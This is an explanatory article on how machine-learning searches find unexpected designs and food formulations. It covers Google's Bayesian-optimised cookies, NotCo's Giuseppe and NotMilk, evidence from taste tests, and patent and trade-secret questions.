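# Non-obvious designs and flavour formulations found by machine learning

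## How does a learned system find a design that experts did not expect?

Engineers, chemists and food companies use machine learning to search for better recipes, materials, antennas and chip layouts, and the search sometimes returns a design that people in the field would not have tried. *Bayesian Optimization for a Better Dessert* (Kochanski, Golovin and colleagues, 2017) describes one of the simplest cases, in which a team at Google used an optimisation program to develop a chocolate chip cookie. The program chose the amounts of the ingredients, and the team baked what it suggested and fed the tasters' scores back to it. The best-rated recipe from the Pittsburgh office contained a quarter of a teaspoon of cayenne pepper to 167 grams of flour. The program had no information about baking or pepper, and picked the next batch by applying a rule to the amounts already tried and their scores.

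A design is *non-obvious* in the everyday sense when specialists did not expect it to work or would not have tried it, though patent law applies a stricter test.

Any search of this kind starts from a *design space*, the set of all designs it may propose. People define that set by choosing which variables may change and within what ranges. On the first day of baking, the cookie team let six things vary, including salt (from none to half a teaspoon), total sugar (150 to 500 grams) and the type of chocolate chip. They held flour, butter, egg and baking soda constant, so the search could propose any combination within those limits but could not propose a cookie with extra butter.

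The *objective* is the number the search is meant to raise or lower. In Pittsburgh it was a taste score. Volunteers ate a control cookie, then rated each experimental cookie as better or worse than the control on a short scale. The score is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used as the objective in place of the real goal, which is a cookie people will enjoy. The score can misrepresent how much people enjoy a cookie. Many tasters liked the cayenne and others did not, but an average score doesn't show that split.

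Baking and tasting take time, so the program cannot try every recipe. It relies on a *surrogate model*, a learned model that predicts the objective for untested designs. In *validation*, someone makes the proposed design and tests it. In the Pittsburgh results, the recipe that the final surrogate model predicted would score highest had 262 grams of sugar, while the recipe that tasters scored highest had 108. Even the tasters' top recipe may be worse than its score, because the highest of many noisy scores tends to be an overestimate (the *optimizer's curse*).

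### One round of Bayesian optimisation

The cookie team used *Bayesian optimisation*, a search that tests a few designs at a time and chooses each one using a surrogate model's predictions and their uncertainty. They ran it with Vizier, Google's internal tuning service. In *Google Vizier*, Golovin, Solnik and colleagues (2017) describe the service's task as black-box optimisation, in which a user can measure the result of any setting but has no formula for that result and no gradient to show which changes would improve it. Each round has four steps.

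The first is to fit the surrogate model. The usual choice is a *Gaussian process*, which gives a predicted score and an uncertainty for every recipe in the design space, baked or not. It rests on a measure of how similar two recipes are. Sexton and Ren (2018), in *Learning an Optimization Algorithm through Human Design Iterations*, use a common one:

r = exp(−Σ λᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ′)²)

Here xᵢ and xᵢ′ are the amounts of ingredient i in the two recipes, and λᵢ sets how quickly a change in that ingredient makes the recipes count as different. The fitting procedure looks for the λ values that best explain the scores so far. Identical recipes have r = 1, and very different ones have r close to 0.

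Take the simplest case, with one baked recipe and no noise in the tasting. Suppose that before any baking the prediction for every recipe is 4.5, with an uncertainty (a standard deviation) of 1, and that the first cookie then scores 5.0. For another recipe with similarity r to that cookie, the prediction becomes 4.5 + 0.5r and the uncertainty √(1 − r²). A near copy with r = 0.95 gets 4.98, give or take 0.31. A recipe with r = 0.1 gets 4.55, and its uncertainty hardly moves from 1. With many baked recipes the same arithmetic runs on matrices:

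μ(x) = m + kᵀ(K + τ²I)⁻¹(y − m)

σ²(x) = s² − kᵀ(K + τ²I)⁻¹k

In these formulas, m is the starting prediction, s is its uncertainty, and y is the list of scores. K holds the covariances between the baked recipes (s² times their similarity), k holds those between the baked recipes and the new recipe x, and τ² allows for noise, such as disagreement between tasters. *BO-Muse* (Gupta, Shilton and colleagues, 2023) gives the same equations with m set to zero.

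Next the program rates each untested recipe by its *expected improvement*. This is the average amount by which the recipe would beat the best score so far, written f*, when any shortfall counts as zero. For a bell-shaped prediction the average has an exact formula:

EI = (μ − f*)Φ(z) + σφ(z), with z = (μ − f*)/σ

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, which here equals the predicted chance that the recipe beats the record. φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z. Suppose the best score so far is 5.0, and a familiar recipe and a strange one are candidates for the next batch.

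| | Familiar recipe | Strange recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted score μ | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| Uncertainty σ | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| z | 1.0 | −0.25 |
| Chance of beating 5.0 | 84% | 40% |
| Expected improvement | 0.084 + 0.024 ≈ 0.11 | −0.080 + 0.309 ≈ 0.23 |

The familiar recipe is about twice as likely to set a record, but the strange one could beat the old record by much more. The formula penalises a terrible cookie no more than a mediocre one, so the system picks the strange recipe to bake.

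In the third step, someone bakes the strange cookie and collects the scores. In the fourth, the program refits the Gaussian process with the new result. If the cookie scores 5.6, that becomes f*, the familiar recipe's z drops to −5 and its expected improvement to almost zero, and the search moves to neighbours of the strange recipe. If it scores 3.9, the predictions for its neighbours and their uncertainty both fall, and the familiar recipe looks like the better choice again.

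Gupta and colleagues use a different selection rule. They add a multiple of the uncertainty to the prediction, μ + cσ, and test the design with the largest total. Of the two recipes above, the strange one has the larger total whenever c exceeds about 0.43. A person chooses c or the formula that sets it, so how far the search moves from familiar designs is partly a human decision.

### Three other routes

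*Evolutionary search* keeps a population of designs, scores them, and breeds the next generation from the better ones. Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific feedback reveals productive regimes beyond training conventions*, ran such a search on a nuclear fuel assembly, a 17 × 17 grid in which 264 positions can hold either ordinary fuel or fuel containing a neutron absorber. To choose a parent, the program drew three layouts and took the best. It mixed the positions of two parents, flipped each position with a probability of 5%, and carried the two best layouts over unchanged. With a population of 40 layouts, fifty generations required 2,000 simulated tests. Odd designs arise here from random changes and recombinations, which don't depend on anyone's idea of a sensible layout.

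*Inverse design* starts from the desired behaviour and searches for a shape or composition that produces it. In one version, engineers run a slow physics simulator on many shapes, train a neural network to predict the simulator's output quickly, and then use the network to search for a design, as some have done for radio circuits. The network is also a surrogate model, but engineers train it before the search begins.

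A language model can also propose the candidates. Lee and colleagues wrote each fuel layout as a string of 289 letters, one per cell, and trained a small model (Gemma 3, with 270 million parameters) on 10,000 such strings. Given a target level of reactivity, the trained model then wrote a new string. None of 10,000 raw strings it generated was valid, so a script had to repair the format each time. A physics simulator scored the repaired layout, and further training made the model more likely to write strings like the better-scoring ones.

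### Why specialists miss good designs

Suppose a base recipe scores 5. Adding either ingredient A or ingredient B alone lowers the score to 4, but adding both raises it to 7. A cook who changes one thing at a time will reasonably reject each ingredient and stop at 5 without trying them together. In *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis*, Jia, Lynch and colleagues (2019) note that people often explore chemical reactions this way and that the method easily gets stuck at a local optimum, a design that is better than similar designs but worse than a less similar one.

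*Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated chip-making task in which six process engineers with doctorates had to etch a deep, narrow hole in silicon dioxide. Even these engineers changed only one or two settings at a time in 95% of their recipes, because a small change lets an engineer work out what caused the result. The algorithms in the same study changed many settings at once and gave no explanation.

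A Bayesian search does not predict the 7 either, but its predictions may be uncertain enough for it to try the combination. Suppose it starts with the earlier prediction (4.5, give or take 1) and receives the three scores 5, 4 and 4, with no noise. If recipes that differ by one addition have a similarity of 0.3, the predicted score for the double addition is about 4.2, with an uncertainty of 0.9. The expected improvement is then 0.09, which makes the combination a serious candidate. With a similarity of 0.7, the prediction is 3.6, the uncertainty is 0.5 and the expected improvement is below 0.001, so the search may well spend its whole budget on other recipes. The method's advantage over the cautious cook therefore depends on how the surrogate model generalises from what people have already baked.

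It also depends on whether strong interactions exist. Wakabayashi, Ogawa and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable self-driving sputtering epitaxy reveals human-usable growth rules for β-Ga2O3 films*, tuned four settings for growing thin films of gallium oxide, a semiconductor. They aimed to minimise the Urbach energy, an optical measure of disorder in the film. Bayesian optimisation reached 182 millielectronvolts by its 56th run. The team's analysis of the data showed that the settings acted almost independently, except that temperature and oxygen flow affected each other. A person then tuned one setting at a time and reached 183 after 58 runs. By adjusting temperature and oxygen flow together from there, the same person reached 163 after 85 runs, better than the machine's best. The person used more runs and followed a rule drawn from the machine's data, so this was not an independent comparison.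 But it does show that tuning one setting at a time can work well when few settings interact, and that the hard part may be learning which pair to tune together.

The next obstacle is the number of possible combinations. Thirty ingredients make 435 pairs and 4,060 triples. If each ingredient can be used in four amounts, the triples alone give almost 260,000 recipes. Kanarik and colleagues put the cost of one test on a real wafer at over a thousand dollars, and say that engineers typically test about a hundred combinations out of potentially many trillions. A surrogate model helps because it uses each test result to estimate the results of similar, untested combinations. *Sample-efficient parameter exploration of the powder film drying process*, for instance, reports finding workable settings for a five-variable process in 40 experiments, about 0.1% of the possible combinations.

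Large numbers of possible recipes are also a problem for algorithms that start from nothing. In the etching task, a randomly chosen recipe had a 0.003% chance of meeting the target. The best engineer met it at a simulated cost of $105,000. Kanarik and colleagues ran three Bayesian algorithms 100 times each, and only 13 of the 300 attempts were cheaper. One attempt that they allowed to continue met the target at $739,000. The best results came when the expert did the early work and narrowed the ranges before an algorithm took over. With the strongest algorithm, this reduced the median cost to $52,000. The engineers' knowledge led them quickly to a promising range of recipes, and the algorithms were better at the slow final adjustments, where several measurements had to be right at the same time.

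Sexton and Ren describe a similar pattern among amateurs. More than 100 people played an online game in which they tuned an electric car and its driving to save energy. Quite a few improved faster at first than the computer did on average, but most gave up well before they got near the best possible solution, and few played more than 50 rounds. Some good designs probably go undiscovered because people get bored or run out of money.

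Psychologists and engineers have studied one form of habit, *design fixation*, in which a designer stays close to an example already seen. In 1991 Jansson and Smith ran the first experiments on it with engineers. Designers who saw an example solution produced a narrower range of designs, and copied features of the example even when those features violated the brief. Linsey, Tseng and colleagues (2010), in *A Study of Design Fixation, Its Mitigation and Perception*, tested academics who teach and study engineering design. The task was to design a device that shells peanuts without electricity. A control group saw only the brief, a second group also saw a poor example, and a third saw the example together with material meant to reduce fixation, such as analogies. The academics showed statistically significant fixation and only partly noticed it, but the extra material reduced it.

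It is less clear how general the effect is. Linsey and colleagues cite work suggesting that fixation is more likely when the example fits the designer's own discipline, and the studies they review have mixed results on whether a warning helps. In one, instructions to avoid the example's faults eliminated the effect. In another, people told to avoid the examples produced designs about as similar to the examples as everyone else's.

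Gupta and colleagues designed their method to counter what they call cognitive entrenchment, experts' tendency to rely too heavily on what has worked before. Their program and a human expert each propose one design per round, and the program explores less familiar designs to make up for the expert's caution. They tried it with a specialist in shields that protect spacecraft from debris. The specialist began with variants of established shields, found two that worked, and then spent four rounds trying unsuccessfully to make them lighter. Up to that point, the program's suggestions had no visible influence. In the next four rounds, the specialist began to borrow from them and arrived at a shield with a polymer outer layer pressed against a metal backing, unlike any established flight hardware. The trial had only one expert and no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether the specialist would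 have found this design without the program.

### How human choices shape the search

A learned system can pick up these habits too, because people choose the examples it learns from. Jia and colleagues looked at 5,010 published crystal structures of one family of metal oxides, each made with the help of an organic molecule called an amine. Chemists had used 415 different amines, but 70 of them, or 17%, accounted for 79% of the structures. To test whether the popular amines worked better, the team picked 55 amines and ran about ten reactions with each, choosing the acidity and quantities at random. At least one good crystal came from 63% of the popular amines and 75% of the unpopular or untried ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

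The same group then trained models to predict which reactions would succeed. A model trained on 467 reactions that people had chosen was right 69% of the time on new reactions, and a model trained on 370 random ones was right 79% of the time. The two models gave different predictions for 23 of the 110 test reactions. The model trained on human choices predicted failure for all 23, but 16 of them worked. The test reactions were also random, which somewhat favours the second model. Still, the direction of the errors fits the explanation that chemists had stayed near conditions they trusted, and that a model trained on their records predicted failure for much of what lay outside those conditions.

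Such gaps can have ordinary causes. *Which Reaction Conditions Work on Drug-Like Molecules?*, an analysis of about 66,000 experiments, lists cost, availability and ease of clean-up among the reasons a reagent may be left out of a test plate even when it would have outperformed the alternatives.

Lee and colleagues add that experts decide what may vary before any optimisation begins, so the training data reflect that decision and a model may learn a convention as if it were a physical law. All 10,000 of their training layouts had exactly 16 absorber rods, and none came near the reactivity target. After training on them, the language model used exactly 16 absorbers in 88.6% of its layouts and never more than 18, although the rules allowed other numbers. Once the team used the simulator's scores to guide the model, its best layouts had 28 to 35 absorbers, and all of these met the target when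 simulated again with greater precision.

The comparison runs indicate that most of the improvement came from letting the number of absorbers vary. On the team's combined score, where lower is better, an evolutionary search held to 16 absorbers finished at 12.38. The same kind of search with a free choice of number reached 1.90, and the language model reached 1.65. Even purely random layouts with anywhere from 0 to 264 absorbers reached 1.77, and random layouts restricted to between 20 and 40 absorbers matched the language model. The language model did succeed more often, with about 20% of its layouts hitting the target, compared with 0.4% of the unrestricted random ones. These results all come from simulation, and nobody has built the assemblies.

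A Gaussian process's uncertainty often fails to reveal such a blind spot. If every example has 16 absorbers, the scores cannot be used to estimate λ for the number of absorbers, so the uncertainty assigned to a layout with 30 is an assumption. The model assigns no uncertainty to a variable that nobody put into it. The 2026 review *Organic Chemistry as a Catalyst for AI Innovation* states more generally that standard uncertainty estimates, including those from Gaussian processes, fail to identify predictions that are unreliable because examples are missing.

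A search can therefore find designs that people did not expect only within the space they gave it. Tight limits often help. In the etching task, the expert's narrower ranges raised the chance of a random recipe meeting the target from 0.003% to 0.27%, a factor of 90. But limits on the wrong variable, as with the 16 absorbers, exclude the good designs, and the search itself may give no sign of this.

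The cookie team set its limits informally. It took the first ranges from recipes on the internet and widened some of them when the best cookies seemed to lie near the edge of a range. In later runs in California, one limit on baking soda came from a spreadsheet error. Cayenne was not an option until the fifth day of baking, when the team added it in five permitted amounts, from none to half a teaspoon. Nuts appear in the original Toll House recipe that Kochanski and colleagues print for comparison, but the team never included them as an option, so the system could not have chosen them however many rounds it ran.

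## What is known about commercial foods and flavours formulated with AI?

NotMilk, a plant-based milk from the Chilean company NotCo, is the best-known product on sale with an unusual recipe credited to a machine. Matías Muchnick, Karim Pichara and Pablo Zamora founded NotCo in 2015, and NotMilk reached American shops in late 2020. It contains pineapple and cabbage juice, a pairing NotCo attributes to its formulation software, Giuseppe, named after Giuseppe Arcimboldo, who painted faces made of vegetables. Nearly everything public about how Giuseppe found the recipe comes from NotCo, which, unlike the Google cookie team, sells the product it describes.

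### How Giuseppe matches plants to milk

The fullest account of the method is a patent application, *Systems and Methods to Mimic Target Food Items Using Artificial Intelligence* (Pichara, Zamora and colleagues, 2020), which describes one database of target foods, such as cow's milk, and another of ingredients. The databases hold physical and chemical measurements, nutritional facts and molecular data for every item. Each ingredient is represented as a point in a space with many dimensions, and the task is to find a mixture that is close to milk in that space.

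A first model picks out the ingredients that matter most for the match. An optimisation step then sets their proportions, for which the application suggests a method called Lasso regression. In its standard form, Lasso looks for the amounts w₁, w₂ and so on that make this total as small as possible:

‖t − Σ wᵢxᵢ‖² + λ Σ |wᵢ|

Here t is the measurements for milk and xᵢ is the same measurements for ingredient i, so the first term is the squared mismatch between milk and the mixture. The second term adds a penalty for every amount used, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. The penalty pushes most of the amounts to exactly zero, which leaves a short list of ingredients.

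Matching a food's measurements can produce odd pairings, because the calculation doesn't consider whether anyone has combined the ingredients before. Suppose, with invented numbers, that milk scores 4 and 2 on two measurements, oats score 1 and 1, ingredient A scores 3 and 0, and ingredient B scores 1 and 2. The best match using oats alone is three parts, which give 3 and 3, a sum of squared differences from milk of 2. A alone can't get below 4 and B alone can't get below 7.2, so a cook who tried the three one at a time would settle on oats. But one part of A with one part of B gives 4 and 2, which matches milk exactly.

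A weighted sum of what the ingredients contain cannot by itself predict a compound that forms when two ingredients react. Muchnick says in FoodNavigator-USA's *NotCo granted US patent for AI technology* (2021) that NotCo also had to train the software on processing, because heat can produce aromas that the raw ingredient lacks. In the patent application, a separate neural network generates the cooking steps after learning from existing recipes that people have tagged by hand. Such a network learns which steps usually follow one another, so any novelty is more likely to lie in the choice of ingredients than in the cooking.

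NotCo has been open about using a proxy as its objective. Pichara, its technology chief, recalls in Green Queen's *NotCo’s AI is Revolutionising the Food Industry* (2025) that his main assumption was that data scraped from the web could stand in for flavour and texture. Much of the early data had little to do with taste. Aadit Patel, who runs the company's AI products, told The Spoon that the first versions used free data from the US Department of Agriculture's website.

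So people have to taste the results. Muchnick told The Spoon that fifteen chefs cook the proposed recipes and a trained sensory panel scores them on many aspects, and that the scores go back into the algorithm. Fernando Machado, then the company's marketing chief, put it more simply in a talk transcribed by P&G Signal (2023), saying that the software produces five recipes, the chefs report which was best, and the software produces another five. The teams test more than 100 recipes a month, according to PMI's *Marcos Zanon*, a profile of a NotCo developer.

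This process is close to the cookie team's loop, with a chemical target added at the start. The chefs may also change a recipe by hand, and the application describes a database for storing their versions. When they do, the finished product is partly their work, but NotCo has not published a record of which changes came from the chefs. A patent doesn't provide that record either, because companies write patents broadly to cover whatever they might do. NotCo also holds a patent on a different approach, *Neural network method of generating food formulas* (Navon, Hausman and colleagues, 2021).

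### What the ingredient list shows

FoodNavigator-USA printed the label of the 2% version of NotMilk, which lists seventeen ingredients: water, pea protein, chicory root fibre, pineapple juice concentrate, coconut oil, sunflower oil, virgin coconut oil, cabbage juice concentrate, natural flavours, salt, two gums, three mineral salts and two vitamins. American labels generally list ingredients in descending order of weight. A 240 ml glass has 3 grams of fibre, and chicory root fibre is nearly all fibre, so the glass can hardly contain more than about 4 grams of it. The pineapple concentrate comes next on the list, so it weighs no more than the chicory root fibre, and the cabbage concentrate comes later, after three oils.

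Aroma compounds work in tiny amounts, so a few grams of pineapple and cabbage could still matter. The company says they supply *lactones*, ring-shaped molecules that help give dairy products their creamy smell. FoodNavigator-USA reports that Giuseppe identified pineapple and cabbage as a combination that would generate lactones. In TIME, Muchnick says the two react to form lactones when processed correctly. Neither article reports lactone levels in the finished drink or in the same drink without the cabbage.

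That measurement would be useful because the label lists two other possible sources of a milky smell. Virgin coconut oil gets much of its smell from lactones. "Natural flavours" is a legal category that can cover many aroma compounds, and the label doesn't specify which ones are in the carton. The pineapple and cabbage may work as NotCo says, but the other two ingredients could explain the smell without them. Leaving out one ingredient at a time would be an easy way to find out.

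The pea protein in NotMilk, its largest ingredient after water, may not have come from the molecular match. The Batch's *Got Model?* reports that the company added vitamins and vegetable proteins to make the drink nutritionally similar to cow's milk. But a glass of NotMilk has only 4 grams of protein, compared with 10 grams in the dairy product in FoodNavigator-USA's comparison.

Accounts of the company's chicken substitute, NotChicken, disagree about the role of strawberry, its surprising ingredient. Food Dive describes a product with corn flour and strawberry extract. TIME says tomato and strawberry provide part of the flavour. The article that introduces Machado's talk on P&G Signal calls strawberries the main ingredient, but a few paragraphs later Machado calls strawberry "one of the key ingredients". Retellings seem to have exaggerated strawberry's role, from an extract that contributes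 some of the flavour to the main ingredient.

### Taste tests and the missing comparison

Machado told his audience that NotCo's products reach statistical parity with the animal originals and beat their main local competitors. He had a graph but chose not to explain it, and the transcript contains no scores or panel sizes. Grist reports that companies typically keep their internal taste tests private. It describes Nectar, a philanthropic project that publishes blind tastings of plant-based foods, as an exception.

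Nectar's results make it harder to treat a product's good taste as evidence that the software behind it is clever. Green Queen's *These Are the World’s Best Plant-Based Dairy Products, According to 2,000+ Non-Vegans* describes a round of testing in late 2025 that compared 98 dairy-free products with their dairy equivalents. Nectar's director, Caroline Cotto, told Food Ingredients First that one of them, an oat milk for baristas from Califia Farms, reached statistical parity with whole milk. If an oat drink can match whole milk, a plant milk doesn't need unusual ingredients such as pineapple and cabbage to taste right.

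Tasting the finished product cannot show how much Giuseppe contributed to it. Consumer Reports, for example, compared NotMilk with cow's milk and two rival plant milks in a blind tasting, but that tested only the drinks. Testing Giuseppe would require giving similar chefs the same budget and ingredients, without the software, and comparing their results with NotCo's. Pichara told Green Queen that NotCo has never made such a comparison because it was an AI company from the start. He thinks it might never have reached the NotMilk formula without the technology. Muchnick has allowed that enterprising chefs with unlimited ingredients might have stumbled on it.

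The company cites its development speed instead of offering a comparison. According to PMI, NotCo took 18 months to develop its first product, a mayonnaise, and two months to develop NotChicken. The software had more data by then, but the staff also had more practice, and the two products posed different problems. The reported times are also imprecise. NotCo made a plant-based custard for Shake Shack in three months according to TIME, and in three weeks according to Machado, who may have been counting only the time to a prototype.

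There is also little public information about failures. A company that tests 100 recipes a month tests 1,200 a year, but the public hears about only a handful. Pichara remembers the first batches as having "very crazy colours and flavours", but it is unclear how many of the strange suggestions were simply bad. If most were, the chefs and tasters did the real selecting, and a random list of ingredients might have served them nearly as well. This is plausible because random layouts did almost as well as the language model's in the fuel-assembly study. NotCo has published no comparable study for food.

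Surprising ingredients are also useful to the company as publicity. Machado said he had picked out the strawberry "just to make the point", and described plans to sell very small batches of odd products at a loss, beginning with plant-based fried chicken skin. He called the scheme "more of a marketing thing than a source of revenue". QOSHE's *Meet The AI Company Food Conglomerates Call* (2026), a repost of a Forbes profile, describes NotCo's whole line of foods as a way to advertise what the software can do. The pineapple and the strawberry are famous partly because someone chose to talk about them, while ordinary ingredients such as gellan gum don't get the same publicity.

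### From surprising recipes to faster reformulation

IBM tried the idea earlier with Chef Watson, which it demonstrated from a food truck in 2014. The program generated huge numbers of ingredient combinations and ranked them partly by how pleasant they would be, as predicted from their chemistry, and partly by how surprising they were compared with existing recipes. One result was a burrito with beef, apricot, edamame and dark chocolate. Because the ranking rewarded surprise, strange recipes were an intended result, whereas in NotCo's published method they are a by-product of matching.

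The spice company McCormick announced in 2019 that it was using IBM's models to develop seasonings and expected to cut development time by up to two thirds. The first products were mixes for Tuscan chicken, bourbon pork tenderloin and New Orleans sausage, all conventional flavours. IBM also worked with the fragrance house Symrise to build Philyra, a system trained on a large archive of perfume formulas. A human perfumer adjusted its results to produce two perfumes for the Brazilian company O Boticário.

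NotCo also has a scent model, the Generative Aroma Transformer, which it presented in 2024, according to The Spoon's coverage page *NotCo*. A user types a description, such as an ocean breeze on a tropical island. One half of the model encodes the description, and the other generates a formula molecule by molecule. A separate network has converted each molecule's atoms and bonds into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar molecules, so the model can treat them alike. NotCo says that in blind smell tests, people could not tell its fragrances from those of human perfumers working to the same brief. It is hard to judge how much this means, because the coverage doesn't include how many people took part or how much two perfumers' fragrances would have differed. The model also learned from past fragrance formulas, so one would roughly expect its fragrances to pass for a perfumer's. The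 result is evidence of competence and speed, but little evidence that the model can find scents perfumers would not have thought of.

By 2026 NotCo had largely stopped selling food itself. Pressinott (2026), in *NotCo vende operação no Brasil e acelera recuo internacional da foodtech*, reports that Kraft Heinz took over the business in the United States and Canada in early 2025, that the Argentine food company Molinos Río de la Plata agreed in June 2026 to buy the units in Argentina and Uruguay, and that a Brazilian investment group called Ferrara bought the Brazilian unit that September. Mishra (2026), in *Molinos Rio de la Plata to buy NotCo units in Argentina, Uruguay*, also reports the Molinos deal. iProUP's *La startup foodtech regional más conocida dejó de vender comida* (2026) links Ferrara to the chocolate maker Ferrero, but the other reports do not, and iProUP may have confused it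 with a similarly named American sweet company that is connected to Ferrero. Olmos (2026), in *NotCo continúa su repliegue en la región*, adds that NotCo has closed its Mexican business and that the Chilean one has limited time to show a profit. FoodBev Media could not get NotCo to confirm the Mexican closure for its report *NotCo sells Brazil operations to Ferrara, reportedly shuts down Mexico business*.

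According to the Forbes profile, written before the sales, NotCo's food division was growing by around 30% a year but was still unprofitable, while its software business brought in an estimated $75 million a year at a healthy margin. NotCo has moved towards the more profitable business. This doesn't show that the recipes were bad, because a product can taste good and still lose money on distribution.

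Clients mostly buy help with existing products. Ferrero came to NotCo after cocoa prices surged in 2024, looking for ways to change ingredients without changing the taste. This is nearly the opposite of searching for surprising formulations, since ideally no customer notices the change. The ice cream company Magnum, in its own announcement, stresses solving formulation problems "in record time".

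The big flavour houses, which supply food manufacturers with flavourings, make similar offers. FoodBev Media's *Givaudan launches AI platform to accelerate food and beverage reformulation* describes Atom 3.0, which adjusts taste, colour, texture and nutrition together while tracking cost and regulation. The main examples are a sweetener blend with a profile like sugar's and a recipe with less sodium. FoodBev Media's *IFF launches AI-powered tool for food and beverage concept development* describes Concept Muse, launched in November 2026, which turns a prompt into a product story, a mock-up picture and a list of suggested technologies in minutes rather than weeks. It doesn't produce conventional formulas, and IFF calls it "human-guided, not on autopilot". Neither company based its launch on a formula that surprised its own experts. Such formulas may exist, but a flavour house with a valuable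 one has good reason to keep it secret.

### Who owns a formula that a machine proposed?

Under American law, an invention can be patented only if it would not have been obvious, at the time of filing, to a person of ordinary skill in the field. How the invention was made does not count against it, so the same test applies to a formula from software as to one from a chef. The test can be hard for foods to pass. In *In re Levin* (1949), an appeals court held that adding or removing common ingredients does not earn a patent unless the ingredients work together to produce something new, unexpected and useful.

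If pineapple and cabbage really do react to form lactones, and a chemist would not have predicted it, laboratory data showing the reaction could support a patent claim to the mixture, but the fact that a program picked them would not. NotCo's 2020 application instead claims the procedure for generating recipes, and none of its twenty claims mentions either ingredient. When NotCo announced its first American patent, Pichara spoke in Progressive Grocer's *NotCo Solidifies U.S. Presence With AI Patent* of "different and unexpected plant combinations". The word "unexpected" has a legal use as well as a commercial one, because patent examiners look for evidence that a result was unexpected.

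The test may also get harder to pass, because the imaginary person of ordinary skill is assumed to have the ordinary tools of the trade. Once every product developer has formulation software, a mixture that the software readily generates might count as obvious, even if it looks odd to a cook. Courts have not yet settled how far to accept this argument.

In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a federal appeals court ruled that only a human can be an inventor under American patent law, and Britain's Supreme Court ruled the same way under British law the following year. Guidance that the US Patent and Trademark Office issued in November 2025 treats AI as a tool. The test is whether a person *conceived* the invention, meaning that the person formed a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working thing. A chef who reworks a machine's draft until it foams properly has a decent case, while someone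 who types in "milk from plants" and accepts the first answer has a weak one and may have nothing to patent. Hyslop (2026), in *Who owns the recipe when AI does the inventing?*, therefore stresses human contributions and development records. NotCo's patents name people as inventors. Patent Leaderboard's *Issued Patents 2025* (2025) lists Pichara, Muchnick and Orlando Vasquez on the patent issued in January 2025 under the same title as the 2020 application.

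Many recipes will be kept as trade secrets instead. Trade-secret law needs no human inventor and has no test of obviousness, but the owner must take reasonable care to keep the information secret, and the information must have value because others don't know it. A label lists the ingredients but not the exact amounts or the processing. Anyone may buy a product and analyse it, however, and Giuseppe's method begins by analysing other people's food. Companies can also lose control of their secrets by entering them into a supplier's software, which is why Hyslop tells producers to read the terms on data sharing. According to FEN, University of Chile's *FEN Alumnus Matías Muchnick and NotCo Headline Forbes Feature* (2026), some of NotCo's clients now run a version of Giuseppe inside their own cloud systems and train it on recipes they want to keep secret.

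## Do recipes found by an optimiser hold up when people taste them?

NotCo keeps its taste scores private, but two research teams have published searches that optimised recipes for tasters' scores. Google's 2017 study covered cookies, and *Expert-Guided Bayesian Optimization for Sustainable Protein Design* (Thomas, Zaverdinos and colleagues, November 2026) covered plant-based yogurt and cottage cheese. Both teams found recipes that tasters scored highly, but neither reports retesting its best recipe with new tasters against a good standard one.

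### Google's cookies

The cookie team ran 144 experiments, 90 in Pittsburgh and 54 at Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. The two sites measured taste differently.

At each tasting in Pittsburgh, about 31 people handed in forms, and each rated around ten recipes by comparing half-cookies with a control. The control was a shop-bought cookie for the first four days of baking. Kochanski and colleagues report that by the fifth day tasters regularly preferred the experimental cookies, so the team began to bake a plain chocolate chip cookie as the control. This made the test fairer, because a fresh cookie has an advantage over a packaged one.

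The California tests had no control cookie. The experimental cookie was one of about four desserts at lunch, and anyone who took one could rate it on a tablet near the exit, from 1 ("Unpleasant. Don't do that again") to 7 ("Nearly the best chocolate chip cookie I've ever had"). Diners rated only about seven of every hundred cookies, but a typical recipe still received around 56 ratings. The highest average was 5.4, between "very good" and "excellent". Even leaving aside the optimizer's curse, that score is hard to interpret, since the same diners might have given an ordinary fresh cookie 5.2.

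Because the California cookies were part of a normal lunch, Google's food service insisted that its chefs could edit or veto any recipe. When a chef changed one, the team entered the edited version in the database instead of the machine's suggestion, so the surrogate model learned from what people had eaten. Most of the edits came early, and the chefs later became more willing to bake odd suggestions unchanged. The paper doesn't list the edits, so we don't know how much the chefs contributed to the California cookie.

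Conditions changed too much between stages for a direct comparison of scores. Kochanski and colleagues instead calculated, for each stage, how far the best recipe stood above random recipes from the same design space:

z = (μ_peak − μ_random) / √(σ_peak² + σ_random²)

μ_peak is the surrogate model's prediction for its best recipe, and σ_peak is the uncertainty of that prediction. μ_random is the average prediction for random recipes, and σ_random combines the spread of those predictions with their uncertainty.

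| Stage | Recipes baked | z of the predicted best recipe | Average z of the recipes baked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh, day 1 | 6 | 2.9 | −0.06 |
| Pittsburgh, days 2–4 | 35 | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| Pittsburgh, days 5–8 | 49 | 1.6 | 0.02 |
| California | 54 | 1.8 | 0.32 |

A z of 0.91 means roughly that the model's best recipe has a predicted 82% chance of tasting better than a random one, and a z of 1.8 means 96%. The baked recipes average close to zero because many of the search's trials test unfamiliar recipes, some of them bad.

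These are predicted scores rather than tasting results, and the most impressive one is based on only six recipes. A z-score also depends on how bad the random recipes are, so an equally good cookie would get a higher z-score in a design space with more bad recipes. The team suspects that the 1.6 is partly due to random recipes with far too much cayenne, which lower the random average. It attributes the low 0.91 to the difficulty of baking a bad cookie when the only flavourings are vanilla and orange extract.

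### Cayenne, sugar and the average taster

When Kochanski and colleagues summarise their results as cayenne in Pittsburgh and much less sugar in California, they are describing the recipes their surrogate models predicted would be best. The recipes that people rated highest differ much less, as these amounts (all for 167 grams of flour) show.

| | Sugar (g) | Cayenne (tsp) | Orange extract (tsp) | Chips |
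|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baked control, Pittsburgh | 300 | 0 | 0 | milk |
| Predicted best, Pittsburgh | 262 | 0.25 | 0.375 | dark |
| Best-rated, Pittsburgh | 108 | 0.25 | 0.375 | dark |
| Predicted best, California | 90 | 0.001 | 0.126 | dark |
| Best-rated, California | 127 | 0.125 | 0.12 | milk |

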